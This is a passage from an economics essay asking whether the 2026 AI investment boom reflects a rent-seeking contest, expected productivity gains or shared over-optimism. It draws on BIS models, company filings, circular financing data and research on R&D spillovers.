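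The companies appear to be making room for a very large investment, but they don't appear to expect $10 back for each extra dollar, since Alphabet could surely have raised more than $41 billion in a quarter by offering better terms. On this evidence, they don't act as though they were certain of a $50 trillion prize and limited only by their lenders, though a 10 percent chance of one remains possible.

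Shareholders may limit AI spending more than lenders do. Alphabet's shares fell by almost 13 percent after its October results, cutting its market value by $500 billion, and Amazon's fell by about 7 percent. Both companies had also missed forecasts for revenue and profit, so it's unclear how much AI spending contributed to the falls. Meta's shares rose by more than 5 percent on the day it raised the bottom of its spending range.

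Finance could suddenly become a hard limit on AI spending. According to the BIS, doubts about whether AI investment can last are among the main risks to the world economy. If lenders lost confidence, spending would fall even with the prize unchanged.

The companies' spending limits also depend on one another. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, found $98.5 billion of guarantees in Alphabet's quarterly filing for data centres and power equipment owned by other companies. A small company with Alphabet's guarantee can borrow far more than it could alone. Such guarantees make spending limits less unequal, and in a contest where the biggest spender usually wins, that could raise total spending by more than the extra borrowing.

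#### Chips and power

The clearest example of a binding limit on spending in 2026 is physical. Microsoft wanted to spend more and had the money, but capacity arrived late. *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter after forecasting more than $50 billion. Its finance chief blamed delays in getting capacity from other companies and said that demand still exceeded supply. Microsoft then cut its spending forecast for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion. That is a cut of only about 3 percent, so the limit slowed Microsoft down without changing the scale of its plans.

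Klein also describes a tight supply of AI chips and memory. Unlike a lack of money, a shortage doesn't necessarily limit spending. Companies that want more chips than factories can make bid up the price, so total spending can keep rising while the number of chips barely changes. Some of the growth in spending since 2024 may reflect higher prices, in which case each dollar buys less progress than before.

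The evidence on power is less direct. Alphabet has signed $130.5 billion of data centre and energy leases that haven't started yet, and Anthropic's filing, which Klein quotes, mentions arrangements for dedicated power plants. Companies wouldn't go to this trouble if they could count on the grid, so they must expect power to be scarce in the next few years. But we can't tell from this whether a shortage held back spending in 2026.

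Shortages also encourage companies to commit early. Alphabet's purchase commitments total $924 billion, for chips, servers, electricity and video rights among other things. Some of that will appear as capital expenditure in later years, so adding it to the forecasts would count some money twice. If Alphabet decided in 2027 that the prize was half as large as it had thought, its spending might take years to reflect this, because it would still have to honour its earlier contracts.

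## Do AI firms behave as contest models predict?

In the summer of 2026, economists published two models of the AI boom that use similar spending figures but reach opposite conclusions. In one, companies are in a contest and spend more than the technology justifies. In the other, their spending reflects a forecast of how productive AI will be. A third possibility is that the companies and their investors are too optimistic. Total spending is consistent with all three explanations, but the companies' behaviour offers some clues.

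### A contest model of the boom

*The AI investment race*, by the BIS economist Phurichai Rungcharoenkitkul, is the main attempt to quantify the contest explanation. In this model, firms compete for a few dominant positions that bring in most of the market's revenue. Each firm counts revenue taken from a rival as a gain, although the sector gains nothing from it. Economists call this **business stealing**, and it leads firms to invest more than the technology's return to society justifies.

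Rungcharoenkitkul used company accounts and disclosed deals to set the model's parameters. On conservative assumptions, investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level. It is about three times that level if demand is less elastic, meaning that a price cut raises sales by less. If these multiples applied to the $795 billion that the hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026, the efficient amount would be $530 billion in the first case and $265 billion in the second. The multiples compare spending with the efficient amount, not with the prize, so they aren't dissipation rates.

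An example much simpler than the BIS model shows why elasticity matters. Two firms each have 50 units of computing capacity and divide $100 billion in revenue in proportion to capacity. One of them adds a unit.

| | Demand fairly elastic | Demand much less elastic |
|---|---|---|
| New revenue for the industry | $0.60 billion | $0.10 billion |
| Revenue taken from the rival | $0.20 billion | $0.45 billion |
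| Total gain for the firm that expands | $0.80 billion | $0.55 billion |

If the extra unit costs $0.5 billion, the firm should buy it in both cases. But in the second case the industry pays $0.5 billion for $0.1 billion of new revenue.

The model assumes that AI companies are in a contest and is used to calculate how much they would over-invest as a result, so the figure of 1.5 isn't evidence that they are in a contest.

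Debt makes a bust worse. AI hardware is specialised, so a company that has to sell its chips in a bust will find few buyers outside the industry, and those inside it will be short of money too. A lender that advances 70 against chips that cost 100 gets everything back if they sell for 80, but loses 30 if they sell for 40 in a fire sale. In the model, these losses grow with debt, and larger booms end in deeper busts. Firms also make a bust more likely when they commit money early to get a head start.

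Borrowing can also make rivals bolder. James Brander and Tracy Lewis described this effect in a 1986 paper that *The AI investment race* cites. Suppose a company that is already deep in debt can borrow another 20 for an even chance of earning 30. The bet loses 5 on average, but shareholders gain 5 on average because they keep 10 if it succeeds and have nothing more to lose if it fails and the company goes bankrupt. The lenders lose 10 on average. This matters more for small data-centre companies than for Alphabet or Microsoft, which are far from bankruptcy, and lenders who anticipate the risk will charge more.

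The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* presents two scenarios from the contest model. In "AI delivers", the sector earns its full expected revenue. In "AI disappoints", productivity is 50 percent lower, some partnerships between AI companies break up, and indebted firms have to sell assets cheaply. The BIS calculated the sector's surplus (revenue minus capital expenditure and debt service) for total commitments of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030. The surplus falls as competition pushes commitments up, and it can turn negative if AI disappoints.

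Suppose, for illustration, that the sector spends $3 trillion and expects revenue of $5 trillion. Its surplus is $2 trillion if all goes well and minus $0.5 trillion if revenue halves. If rivalry adds $1 trillion of spending but only $0.5 trillion of revenue, the surplus falls to $1.5 trillion in the good case and minus $1.25 trillion in the bad one. The lower surplus when the technology works is what distinguishes a contest, since any risky investment can lose money in the bad case.

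### Companies that finance their own customers

Many AI companies are linked by both investment and trade. In *Circular relationships among AI firms*, Frost, Kansal and colleagues (2026) call an investment circular if the two companies also do business with each other. They found 972 investment relationships among 1,246 AI firms between 2021 and 2025.

By value, 55 percent of the investment that AI firms received came through deals with other AI firms, and 46 percent of that money was in circular deals, so circular deals supplied about a quarter of the total. By number, only 16 percent of deals between AI firms were circular, so the practice is concentrated in the largest deals. In 64 percent of circular deals, the investor was also the supplier, as when a cloud company buys shares in a laboratory that rents its computers.

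These figures probably overstate circular financing as most people understand it. Frost and colleagues count a relationship as circular if the two firms traded at any time in the five years, even if the investment had nothing to do with the trade. They also count a whole deal as circular when only one of its several investors traded with the target.

Suppliers have ordinary reasons to finance their customers. A cloud company can see how heavily a laboratory uses its computers and how fast the laboratory's business is growing, which a bank can't easily do. The laboratory may want a supplier with a reason to keep serving it when chips are scarce.

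In a contest, these deals can push total spending in either direction. In the lottery for $100 billion, two firms with no stake in each other spend $25 billion each. If A owns 30 percent of B, A's shares are worth $30 billion when B wins, so A gains only $70 billion more by winning than by losing. A then spends less, and the total drops from $50 billion to about $41 billion. But if B could have raised only $5 billion without A's investment, the two firms would have spent about $22 billion between them, so the deal nearly doubles the total. The second case seems closer to the history of OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which could have paid for its early computing out of revenue.

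Circular deals also spread losses. If a laboratory fails, a cloud company that backed it loses both the value of its shares and a large customer. The cloud company may then cancel orders for chips and buildings, which hurts companies that had no dealings with the laboratory. Rungcharoenkitkul finds that one firm's failure can spread this way, especially in a more concentrated network. The BIS adds that outsiders can't easily see how large the risk is, because companies disclose little about these deals and might pledge the same asset to more than one lender. It is also concerned about the engineering and construction firms that build data centres, whose finances are comparatively weak.

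Some expect a bust to do less damage. In October 2025, Dudley (2025), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, described the boom as mainly a stock-market phenomenon and saw little of the borrowing that made the 2008 crisis so severe. In January 2026, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), in *Financing the AI boom*, also judged the risks to financial stability moderate, but expected companies to turn from their own cash to debt. By July 2026, *AI and the global economy* (2026) described the boom as increasingly debt-financed, which weakens Dudley's argument.

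### Spending as a forecast of productivity

Wachter and Wachter assume that AI companies act in their own interest. A company that spends hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres risks bankruptcy unless its profits grow to match, so its spending should reveal what it expects AI to do.

In their model, the AI sector's output depends on its capital K, meaning chips and data centres, and its productivity z:

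output = z¹⁻ᵅ · Kᵅ

Here α is capital's share of income, a number between 0 and 1. Firms keep investing until the last dollar of capital just breaks even. At that point, what it adds to output each year equals the return investors require plus depreciation:

α · (z/K)¹⁻ᵅ = required return + depreciation

The right-hand side doesn't change when productivity rises, so z/K can't change either. If productivity rises by a factor of 2.7, firms will therefore want 2.7 times as much capital. Wachter and Wachter start from the growth in spending and infer that productivity would have to rise by a factor of 2.7 to justify it.

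Spending has grown much faster, from $155 billion in 2022 to an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027, because firms have to catch up to the amount of capital they now want. Suppose a company has capital of 100 that loses a fifth of its value each year, so it normally spends 20 a year on replacements. If it suddenly wants capital of 270 within two years, it has to spend about 114 a year, almost six times as much. After that, it needs to spend only 54 a year on replacements.

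The 2.7-fold rise applies only to the AI sector. By itself, it would add a total of about 5 percentage points to American economic growth by 2030. Wachter and Wachter also allow for further booms of the same size, with a 50 percent chance in each of two years, which raises the extra growth to as much as 58 points. By contrast, Daron Acemoglu earlier estimated, by building up from the tasks AI can do, that AI would raise productivity across the economy by about 0.7 percentage points in ten years.

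The result depends on the 2027 estimate, which no company has confirmed, and on when firms think the productivity gain arrives. Firms have to install capital before a boom to profit from it, so even the possibility of a boom makes them invest more. With a capital share of one third (chosen for illustration), a 50 percent chance of another 2.7-fold boom next year would immediately raise the capital firms want by 78 percent. A smaller gain today, combined with hope of another, could therefore explain the same spending.

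### Where the two models disagree

Both models assume that companies invest until the last dollar breaks even, which is also the first-order condition in Tullock's contest. The models differ in where the return on that dollar comes from.

Wachter and Wachter treat a firm's gain from investing as coming from extra output. In a contest, some of that gain comes from rivals, so investment reflects a private gain larger than what the technology adds. In the example with two firms and fairly elastic demand, an outsider who saw a firm pay $0.8 billion for another unit of capacity might conclude that the unit added $0.8 billion to industry revenue, when it added only $0.6 billion. With less elastic demand, the firm would pay up to $0.55 billion for a unit that added $0.1 billion.

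This is a good objection, but it reduces the figure of 2.7 less than it might seem to. Cloud companies were already taking customers from each other before the boom. If business stealing inflated investment by the same proportion in 2022 and 2027, it cancels out when Wachter and Wachter compare the two years. It lowers the figure only if it became stronger between those years. Suppose there was no business stealing in 2022 and that by 2027 a firm's private gain from extra capital was a third larger than the industry's gain. With the same capital share of one third, firms would want about 54 percent more capital for that reason alone, and the implied rise in productivity would be about 1.75-fold instead of 2.7-fold.

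The incentive to race has probably become stronger. The BIS thinks firms may be racing partly because they expect only a few eventual winners, and there was less reason to expect this in ordinary cloud computing. Investment could also understate what AI adds, since customers may gain far more from it than they pay.

### What would tell the explanations apart?

The three explanations predict somewhat different behaviour:

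| | Contest | Expected productivity | Shared over-optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to rivals | Budgets depend on what rivals do | Budgets depend on a company's own customers | Budgets rise and fall together |
| Laggards | Often spend less, unless losing is very costly | Spend what their own customers justify | Keep spending, and newcomers join them |
| Expected profit | Close to zero if spending is highly decisive | Zero on the last dollar, positive overall | High in forecasts, low in results |
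| Capacity sold in advance | Not necessarily | Mostly | Yes, if customers are over-optimistic too |
| Company value compared with money invested | Little higher if spending is highly decisive | Higher | Higher until results disappoint |

The evidence on each is thin, and several of these tests are less decisive than they look.

### Do companies respond to their rivals?

Between June and October, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all raised their spending forecasts for 2026. These increases are consistent with a race, but better models and growing demand would have led all three to spend more even if none had been watching the others.

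Contest theory doesn't predict that rivals will match each other's spending dollar for dollar. In the $100 billion lottery, if B raises its spending from $25 billion to $36 billion, A's best reply is to cut its own from $25 billion to $24 billion. A would also choose $24 billion if B cut its spending to $16 billion. The best reply changes much only when the firms are far apart. It rises from $21 billion to $24 billion if B goes from $9 billion to $16 billion, and falls from $21 billion to $16 billion if B goes from $49 billion to $64 billion. If near-equal firms didn't respond strongly to each other's spending, that would therefore be weak evidence against a contest between them.

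A better test would use a change in one company's spending that was unrelated to demand for AI. Microsoft's cut to its 2026 forecast is a candidate, because late deliveries caused it. But the cut was small, and Microsoft's rivals reported in the same month, so any effect is hard to see.

#### What executives say

On Alphabet's results call in July 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai said that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. In September 2025, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg said on a podcast that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that the risk of moving too slowly was higher.

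A monopolist might make the same statements, even though they sound like descriptions of a contest. Suppose a company loses $3 for every unit of demand it can't serve and $1 for every unit of capacity it can't use. With or without rivals, it should build enough to meet demand three times out of four, so it will usually have some capacity to spare.

The shortage cost of 3 per unit depends on competition. Customers a monopolist can't supply mostly wait, so a shortage might cost it only 1 per unit, and it would build enough to meet demand half the time. A competitor's customers can go elsewhere and may not come back. Zuckerberg's reason for spending was closer to the competitor's. He said he feared that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrived early, a company that had planned for a later date would be poorly positioned. This fear of losing to a rival is the best evidence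 here that rivalry affects budgets, but it is only what a chief executive chose to say in public, to an audience that included investors he had to persuade to accept the spending.

Pichai also said that Alphabet could use any excess capacity elsewhere in its business. In contest terms, the loser gets some of its bid back. In the all-pay auction, this leads firms to bid more without making them any better off.

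Companies outside the race have been more sceptical. In December 2025, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, estimated on the *Decoder* podcast that filling a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $80 billion. Companies had announced plans for around 100 gigawatts, which would cost $8 trillion and require about $800 billion of profit a year just to pay the interest. IBM has little to gain from the race and may like to see its larger rivals criticised, but the calculation doesn't depend on its motives. Its weak point is the 100 gigawatts, since companies can cancel announced plans.

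Pablo Hernández de Cos, the head of the BIS, has made the contest argument directly, warning that competition for market share may already have caused over-investment (quoted in a Chinese news report, 金融界's *BIS警告：AI投资热潮或酿系统性风险*, 2026). But BIS economists built a contest model, so his view and theirs aren't independent evidence.

### Do laggards give up?

In most models of races that unfold over time, a firm that falls far enough behind slows down or stops spending. There is little sign of this in AI. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar work in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of active text models rose from 22 to 453.

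Most of the newcomers probably aren't trying to build the leading model, so the count is weak evidence of who is in the race for transformative AI. It does show that the leaders haven't deterred new firms from entering, even though the OECD describes the market as highly oligopolistic, with high entry costs.

Oracle is a more useful case because it has been the smallest spender of the five hyperscalers. Its capital expenditure was $21 billion in 2025, and Wachter and Wachter put it at $105 billion in 2027. Oracle expects revenue of only $90 billion in its 2027 financial year, and in February 2026 it announced a plan to raise $50 billion for the expansion. A discouraged contestant would cut its spending instead. But Oracle rents out computers and doesn't build leading models, so it may be better described as a supplier to the contestants.

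Laggards can also stay in a contest because they expect new methods to erase the leaders' advantage, are competing for second or third place, or can't tell how far behind they are. Their persistence therefore rules out little beyond the simplest race, in which spending alone determines the outcome and only one firm wins.

### Are profits close to zero?

Anthropic's November 2026 filing offers an unusually clear view of one contestant. As Fortune reported, its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, or about 3 percent of revenue, after an operating profit in the second quarter. It mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing. (Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that convert into shares.)

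So a laboratory with extraordinary growth was spending about as much as it earned. Full dissipation would look roughly like this, but so would a fast-growing company spending this year's revenue on next year's product. Contest theory concerns expected profit over the whole race, which one quarter's results can't measure.

Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace, or a little over one year's if revenue grew tenfold. Quarterly revenue growth had already slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, although 47 percent a quarter would still multiply revenue by almost five in a year. Whether the commitments prove reasonable depends on revenue growth, which nobody can forecast with much confidence.

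*The AI Gold Rush* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, points out that laboratories pay for training, data and talent while competing on price, but infrastructure suppliers earn money whichever model wins. This fits Posner's point that part of the spending can become extra income for the suppliers of scarce inputs. A contest with scarce inputs would produce the low profits at the laboratories and the high profits at Nvidia, but so would a simple shortage of chips.

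Reported profits may also be too high because AI chips wear out or become obsolete within one to three years, according to *Lifespan of AI Chips* on CITP Blog, which is run by a technology policy centre at Princeton. Suppose a company buys $120 billion of chips and spreads the cost over six years, recording an expense of $20 billion a year. If the chips last only three years, the true expense is $40 billion a year, and a reported profit of $15 billion is actually a loss of $5 billion.

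Part of the evidence for such short lives comes from an unnamed Google architect who was talking about physical wear, but obsolescence may matter more. Nvidia's newer GB200 runs models four to five times as fast as its H100, so an H100 can still work well but earn very little. But when demand exceeds supply, as Microsoft said it did in October 2026, customers still pay for old chips. AI chips may therefore have long lives only if the boom continues.

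### Who has bought the capacity?

Many of the companies building data centres already have customers, whereas companies building only to get ahead of rivals might build first and look for customers later. Wachter and Wachter based their 2027 estimates partly on signed agreements. OpenAI has committed to use two gigawatts of Amazon's own AI chips, and Anthropic has committed to use five. Alphabet has contracts to supply its chips to others, with most of the revenue due in 2027.

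This counts against the idea that the hyperscalers are building without regard to demand. But some of the largest buyers are laboratories that are also contestants, and the hyperscalers partly finance them. When Amazon sells capacity to Anthropic, Anthropic takes on the risk that nobody will want it, but Amazon still bears some of that risk through its shares in Anthropic. Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments and its suppliers' order books partly record the same contracts.

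To know whether demand justifies the construction, we would need to look at the businesses and people who pay the laboratories. Anthropic's revenue is the best evidence of this kind, and it supports the productivity explanation more than anything else here does. Customers were paying at a rate of $68 billion a year, more than ten times as much as a year earlier. But we can't tell from this revenue whether Anthropic added that value or took the sales from OpenAI.

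Contracts that companies sign early because of shortages can also be misleading. The BIS warns that they may increase over-investment, as firms commit years ahead to capacity they may not need. Microsoft's commitments for leases that hadn't yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026. A company afraid of being left without capacity would sign such leases whether its fear came from its customers' orders or its rivals' purchases.

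### Share prices and debt

The companies' share prices imply large profits. If investors expected spending to use up the whole prize, they wouldn't value the companies' AI businesses at much more than the money that went into them. The BIS calculates that, to justify their share prices, the largest American companies would need faster long-term earnings growth than many of them, including some very fast-growing technology firms, have achieved in the past.

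Investors evidently don't expect full rent dissipation, but they may be wrong. Both the productivity explanation and over-optimism predict high valuations. The hyperscalers' share prices also include the value of their other businesses.

*Financing the AI boom* found that share prices had run far ahead of what debt markets implied. The BIS later reported that investors were paying slightly more to insure against default by some AI companies, even as share prices stayed high. This gap could mean that shareholders are too optimistic. But it would also appear if everyone agreed that AI offered a small chance of an enormous prize, because shareholders get most of the gain if the bet succeeds, while lenders get only their interest and share the losses if it fails. Neither market need be wrong for the gap to exist.

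### Shared over-optimism

The BIS compares the AI boom with earlier booms in canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the internet in the late 1990s. Each technology was a genuine breakthrough but attracted more capital than its commercial returns could justify, and each boom ended with a fall in investment and a recession. *The AI Boom Is America's Bubble and Europe's Problem*, from IEP@BU, a policy institute at Bocconi University, concludes that AI looks enough like a bubble to be called one, but acknowledges that bubbles are hard to identify in advance.

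The BIS's list leaves out technologies that attracted investment without a crash, so it can't show how often such booms end in a crash. But its examples show that spending can be far too high even when nobody expects to waste money. Rivalry may also have contributed to those episodes, since railway companies competed for routes.

Companies can overspend without being irrational. Suppose the market for AI is worth $100 billion and five companies each estimate its value independently, with a typical error of $30 billion. Their average estimate will be about right, but the highest will on average be about $135 billion, and the company with that estimate will probably spend the most. Pooling their estimates would help, but rivals have little reason to do that. Pooling also wouldn't correct a mistake they all made, which is quite likely when they read the same research, hire from the same small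 group of people and borrow from the same investors.

Companies in a contest can foresee that the industry will over-invest and still be right to take part, whereas over-optimistic companies will be surprised. If data centres are half empty in 2028 and the companies write off their value, over-optimism will look like the better explanation, but if the data centres are full and the companies still earn little, a contest will. Up to late 2026, most surprises had been favourable, with demand above supply at Microsoft and a twelvefold rise in revenue at Anthropic. That is evidence against over-optimism so far, but earlier booms also brought mostly favourable surprises until shortly before they ended.

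VoxEU's *Of AI bubbles and crashes* argues that innovation bubbles can bring real benefits when shareholders finance them, and that policymakers should worry mainly if AI investment comes to rely on bank credit.

A bust could also help the strongest contestants. Wheeler (2026) warns in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger* that dominant companies might absorb their failing rivals, as happened with railways, unless regulators act first. If a bust let a cash-rich company buy $100 billion worth of a rival's data centres for $40 billion, the $60 billion gain could cover heavy losses. A company that expected to be one of the buyers might therefore keep building even if it was sure the industry had already built too much.

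## Is the money spent in the race wasted?

Rivals can spend as much as a prize is worth to the winner and still leave the world better off. Suppose a technology is worth 1,000 to society, with 100 going to its maker as profit and 900 to everyone else as benefits. If rivals waste a total of 100 competing to be the maker, society still gains 900.

An import licence worth 100 to its holder transfers that 100 from customers, so if importers spend 100 competing for it, society ends up 100 worse off. *Rent Seeking*, an encyclopedia chapter, calls competition that creates value "profit seeking" and reserves "rent seeking" for competition over transfers. The AI race seems to be a mixture of the two.

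A gain of 900 doesn't show that the race was a good idea, though. Suppose a single firm would have built the same technology for 20, but two years later. At an interest rate of 5 percent, waiting two years costs society about 93, so the lone firm's version is worth about 887 today. The race does slightly better, at 900. But if the lone firm would have been only one year slower, its version is worth about 932, and the race wasted 32. (This leaves out any risk of disaster. If hurrying added even two percentage points to that risk, it would cost society another 20.)

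### How much of the gain do innovators keep?

In the example, the maker keeps a tenth of what the technology is worth. William Nordhaus estimated the actual share in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), using data on American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Profits would rise with productivity if innovators kept most of the gains from new technology, while prices would fall along with costs if they kept little. He estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the total value. They captured about 7 percent at first, and competition then reduced that share by about a fifth each year.

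If innovators keep 2.2 percent of the social value they create, a technology worth 1,000 would bring its maker only 22, so even full dissipation would use up very little of that value. But the figure is an average over half a century of productivity growth, including improvements that nobody tried to profit from, and AI companies may expect to keep much more. A prize of $5 trillion, one value consistent with their spending, would imply a social value of about $227 trillion if they kept 2.2 percent. At an interest rate of 10 percent, that is about $23 trillion a year forever, or more than 70 percent of current American GDP. So the companies expect either an extraordinarily valuable technology or a larger share than past innovators got.

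The benefits to users are already visible in individual tasks. Fortune reports that the BIS accepts evidence from studies in which AI typically cuts the time a task takes by 20 to 50 percent. If a worker whose time is worth $40 an hour saves five hours a month with a $20 subscription, the AI company receives a tenth of the $200 benefit. The gain is smaller if the worker spends some of the saved time checking for the AI's mistakes.

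Another approach is to compare all the research an economy pays for with all the growth it gets. Jones and Summers (2020) do this in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* because it captures the net effect of imitation, business stealing and today's research on tomorrow's. Suppose an economy spends 3 percent of its income on research each year, and each year's research makes it permanently 1 percent richer. At an interest rate of 5 percent, that 1 percent is worth 20 percent of a year's income today, nearly seven times the cost. An evidence review by Innovation Growth Lab (2026) cites estimates of £5 to £20 in social value for each £1 spent on research.

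These are averages, however, and the research that a race adds to what firms would have done anyway may produce far less per dollar.

### Spillovers against business stealing

One firm's research can steal business from other firms, but those firms can also learn from it, which economists call a knowledge spillover. If business stealing is the larger effect, firms may do too much research.

The two effects are hard to separate because firms that use similar technology often sell similar products. In *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated them by measuring two kinds of closeness. Two firms are close in technology if they patent in the same fields, and close in the market if they sell in the same industries. When a firm does more research, firms close to it only in technology should benefit, while firms close to it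 only in the market should suffer.

The study used data on 705 listed American companies from the early 1980s to 2001. A simple correlation could mislead because a promising new field might raise every company's research and productivity together, so the study used changes in research that followed changes in state and federal tax credits. Spillovers clearly outweighed business stealing. The return to society was 55 percent, compared with a private return of about 21 percent.

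Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the work with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. They put the social return at 57.7 percent and the private return at 13.6 percent. Their formulas show where these numbers come from. If a typical firm adds $100 to its stock of research, the yearly effects are:

| Effect of an extra $100 of research | Gain to the firm | Gain to society |
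|---|---|---|
| The firm produces more | $3.50 | $3.50 |
| The firm takes sales from rivals | $10.10 | 0 |
| Other firms learn from the research | 0 | $54.20 |
| Total | $13.60 | $57.70 |

About three quarters of the firm's own return comes from business stealing, yet society would still benefit from more research. Evidence that AI companies are mainly competing for each other's customers therefore doesn't show whether they spend too much.

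The table also gives a rough test for AI. Private and social returns would be equal if spillovers were worth $10.10 instead of $54.20. If AI research produces less than about a fifth of the usual spillovers but is otherwise typical, companies have an incentive to do too much of it.

The estimates depend on strong simplifications. The calculation treats all firms as the same size and equally connected. Lucking and colleagues also assumed that half of the value rivals lose comes from lower output and the rest from lower prices. If all of it came from lower output, the private return would be about 24 percent, still well below the social return.

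When they measured the effects through companies' market values, spillovers looked 48 percent larger from 1995 to 2004 than in the late 1980s, and business stealing looked 38 percent smaller. They attribute this to investors' enthusiasm for research-heavy companies during the dot-com boom. A study that used share prices from the current boom might be too favourable to AI in the same way.

A more basic objection, raised by Arqué-Castells and Spulber (2022) in *Measuring the Private and Social Returns to R&D*, is that the usual method treats all knowledge as leaking out for free, when firms often sell or license it. Once they accounted for sales and licensing, the gap between social and private returns shrank. In a 2022 article from the University of Groningen, Arqué-Castells said that gains from trading technology account for about 10 percent of revenue in their sample of listed companies.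 AI laboratories charge other businesses to use their models, so some of what looks like a spillover from AI is a service those businesses paid for.

Studies of publicly funded research give similar results. Fieldhouse and Mertens, in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, find that public research in the United States has high returns, broadly in line with existing estimates for private or total research. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth*, estimate that the worldwide return to American public research outside defence is about twice the domestic return. But their finding is consistent with knowledge spreading partly through open science, and the leading AI laboratories keep much of their work secret.

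Secrecy also costs money. Posner argued that without patents, inventors would spend heavily on secrecy, which would also slow the spread of knowledge. AI laboratories rely on secrecy more than on patents, but it doesn't seem to work very well, since openly available models have usually caught up with the leading ones within months. This hurts the leaders' profits, but it suggests that AI research still has large spillovers.

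The bigger problem with applying these estimates to AI is that most of the $795 billion the hyperscalers expect to spend in 2026 will go to buildings and equipment rather than research. Two firms can't use the same chip at the same moment the way they can use the same idea. The case for large spillovers therefore applies much better to what laboratories learn from their computers than to the computers themselves.

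### Duplication, ageing chips and diverted talent

Several laboratories train similar models at the same time, and whether this is wasteful depends on how similar their methods are. Suppose a breakthrough is worth 1,000 to society, each attempt costs 20, and each has an independent 30 percent chance of success. One attempt succeeds 30 percent of the time, and at least one of five succeeds 83 percent of the time. The fifth attempt adds about 7 percentage points, which is worth 72, well above its cost of 20. Eight attempts would be best for society. But if all eight laboratories use the same method and succeed or fail together, seven of them spend a total of 140 without improving the odds.

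Duplicate training runs can still be useful after the breakthrough, because customers pay less when two companies sell the same thing. Actual runs are probably partial duplicates, with laboratories sharing a general approach but differing in the details.

According to a commentary on the AI boom in Stanford Economic Review (2026), companies also replace their models too quickly, before people have made full use of the old ones. The argument comes from the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. Suppose a new model adds 5 a year to AI's value to society and also takes 40 a year in profit from an older model's maker. The new model's maker gains up to 45 a year, so its incentive to build the model is far too strong.

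The commentary's argument leaves out how long each gain lasts. If a rival overtakes the new model after six months, the model's maker has earned only 22.5. But if later models build on the improvement, society keeps the gain of 5 a year, which is worth 100 today at an interest rate of 5 percent. Rapid turnover can therefore make the incentive too weak instead of too strong. The argument works better for models that add nothing their successors can use.

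Spending on chips is harder to defend than spending on ideas. A railway built during a mania could still carry trains fifty years later, but an AI chip may be obsolete in three. If such a chip sits idle for its first year, a third of its useful life is lost. A data centre's buildings and power connections last longer. A fire sale, by contrast, mostly transfers wealth from lenders to the buyers, as long as the chips keep running.

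Spending beyond the efficient level usually still produces something. Posner's example was airlines in the 1970s, when regulators kept fares high. Airlines competed by improving service until the extra profit was gone. Passengers liked the better service, but it was worth less to them than it cost, or airlines would have offered it without the high fares. Excess data centres may be similar. If AI investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level, as *The AI investment race* estimates on conservative assumptions, a third of the investment is excess, and the loss is the cost of that third minus whatever the extra capacity is worth to users.

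The race also draws people and electricity away from other uses. When an engineer leaves other work to join an AI laboratory, society loses the value of that work, whatever the laboratory pays. This matters most when the other work was also research. If a scientist leaves a drug company where each dollar of research had a social return of 58 percent, AI research has to return more than 58 percent for society to gain from the move. The evidence for spillovers therefore supports the race less than it first appears to, because it applies to the displaced research too.

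If data centres bid up the price of electricity, households pay more and generators earn more, which is a transfer. If a factory closes because power has become too expensive, society also loses what the factory would have produced.

### When the rent passes to suppliers

When a laboratory pays $100 for a chip, society uses up only the resources that went into making it, which may be worth less than $100. Any rent included in the price is a transfer from one company to another.

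Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, had revenue of $115.8 billion in the quarter ending on 25 October, with a gross margin of 74.8 percent and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). For each $100 of sales, the goods cost Nvidia about $25, research, other expenses and tax took about $19, and the remaining $56 was profit.

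Some of that $56 is an ordinary reward for capital and for past research that might have failed. If an ordinary profit would be $15, about $41 of every $100 is rent. But Nvidia's costs also include other companies' profits, because it buys memory and manufacturing from suppliers that are short of capacity. The resource cost of an AI chip is therefore probably lower than the cost in Nvidia's accounts.

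secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing, puts its sales to hyperscale customers at $60.1 billion. At Nvidia's average profit rate, about $34 billion of that was profit. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter, so very roughly a sixth of their spending may have become profit for Nvidia. (The quarters don't line up exactly, and the four companies may not be the only customers in that category.) Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to its shareholders during the quarter, and they can spend it on something else.

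Star researchers can earn rents in the same way. If a laboratory pays $10 million a year to someone who would otherwise earn $1 million, the extra $9 million is a transfer from the laboratory's shareholders to the researcher.

Because of these transfers, the dissipation rate can overstate how much society loses. But people also compete to receive transfers, as Posner explained with the example of bribery. A bribe itself only moves money from a company to an official, but once officials can collect large bribes, people will spend time and money trying to become officials.

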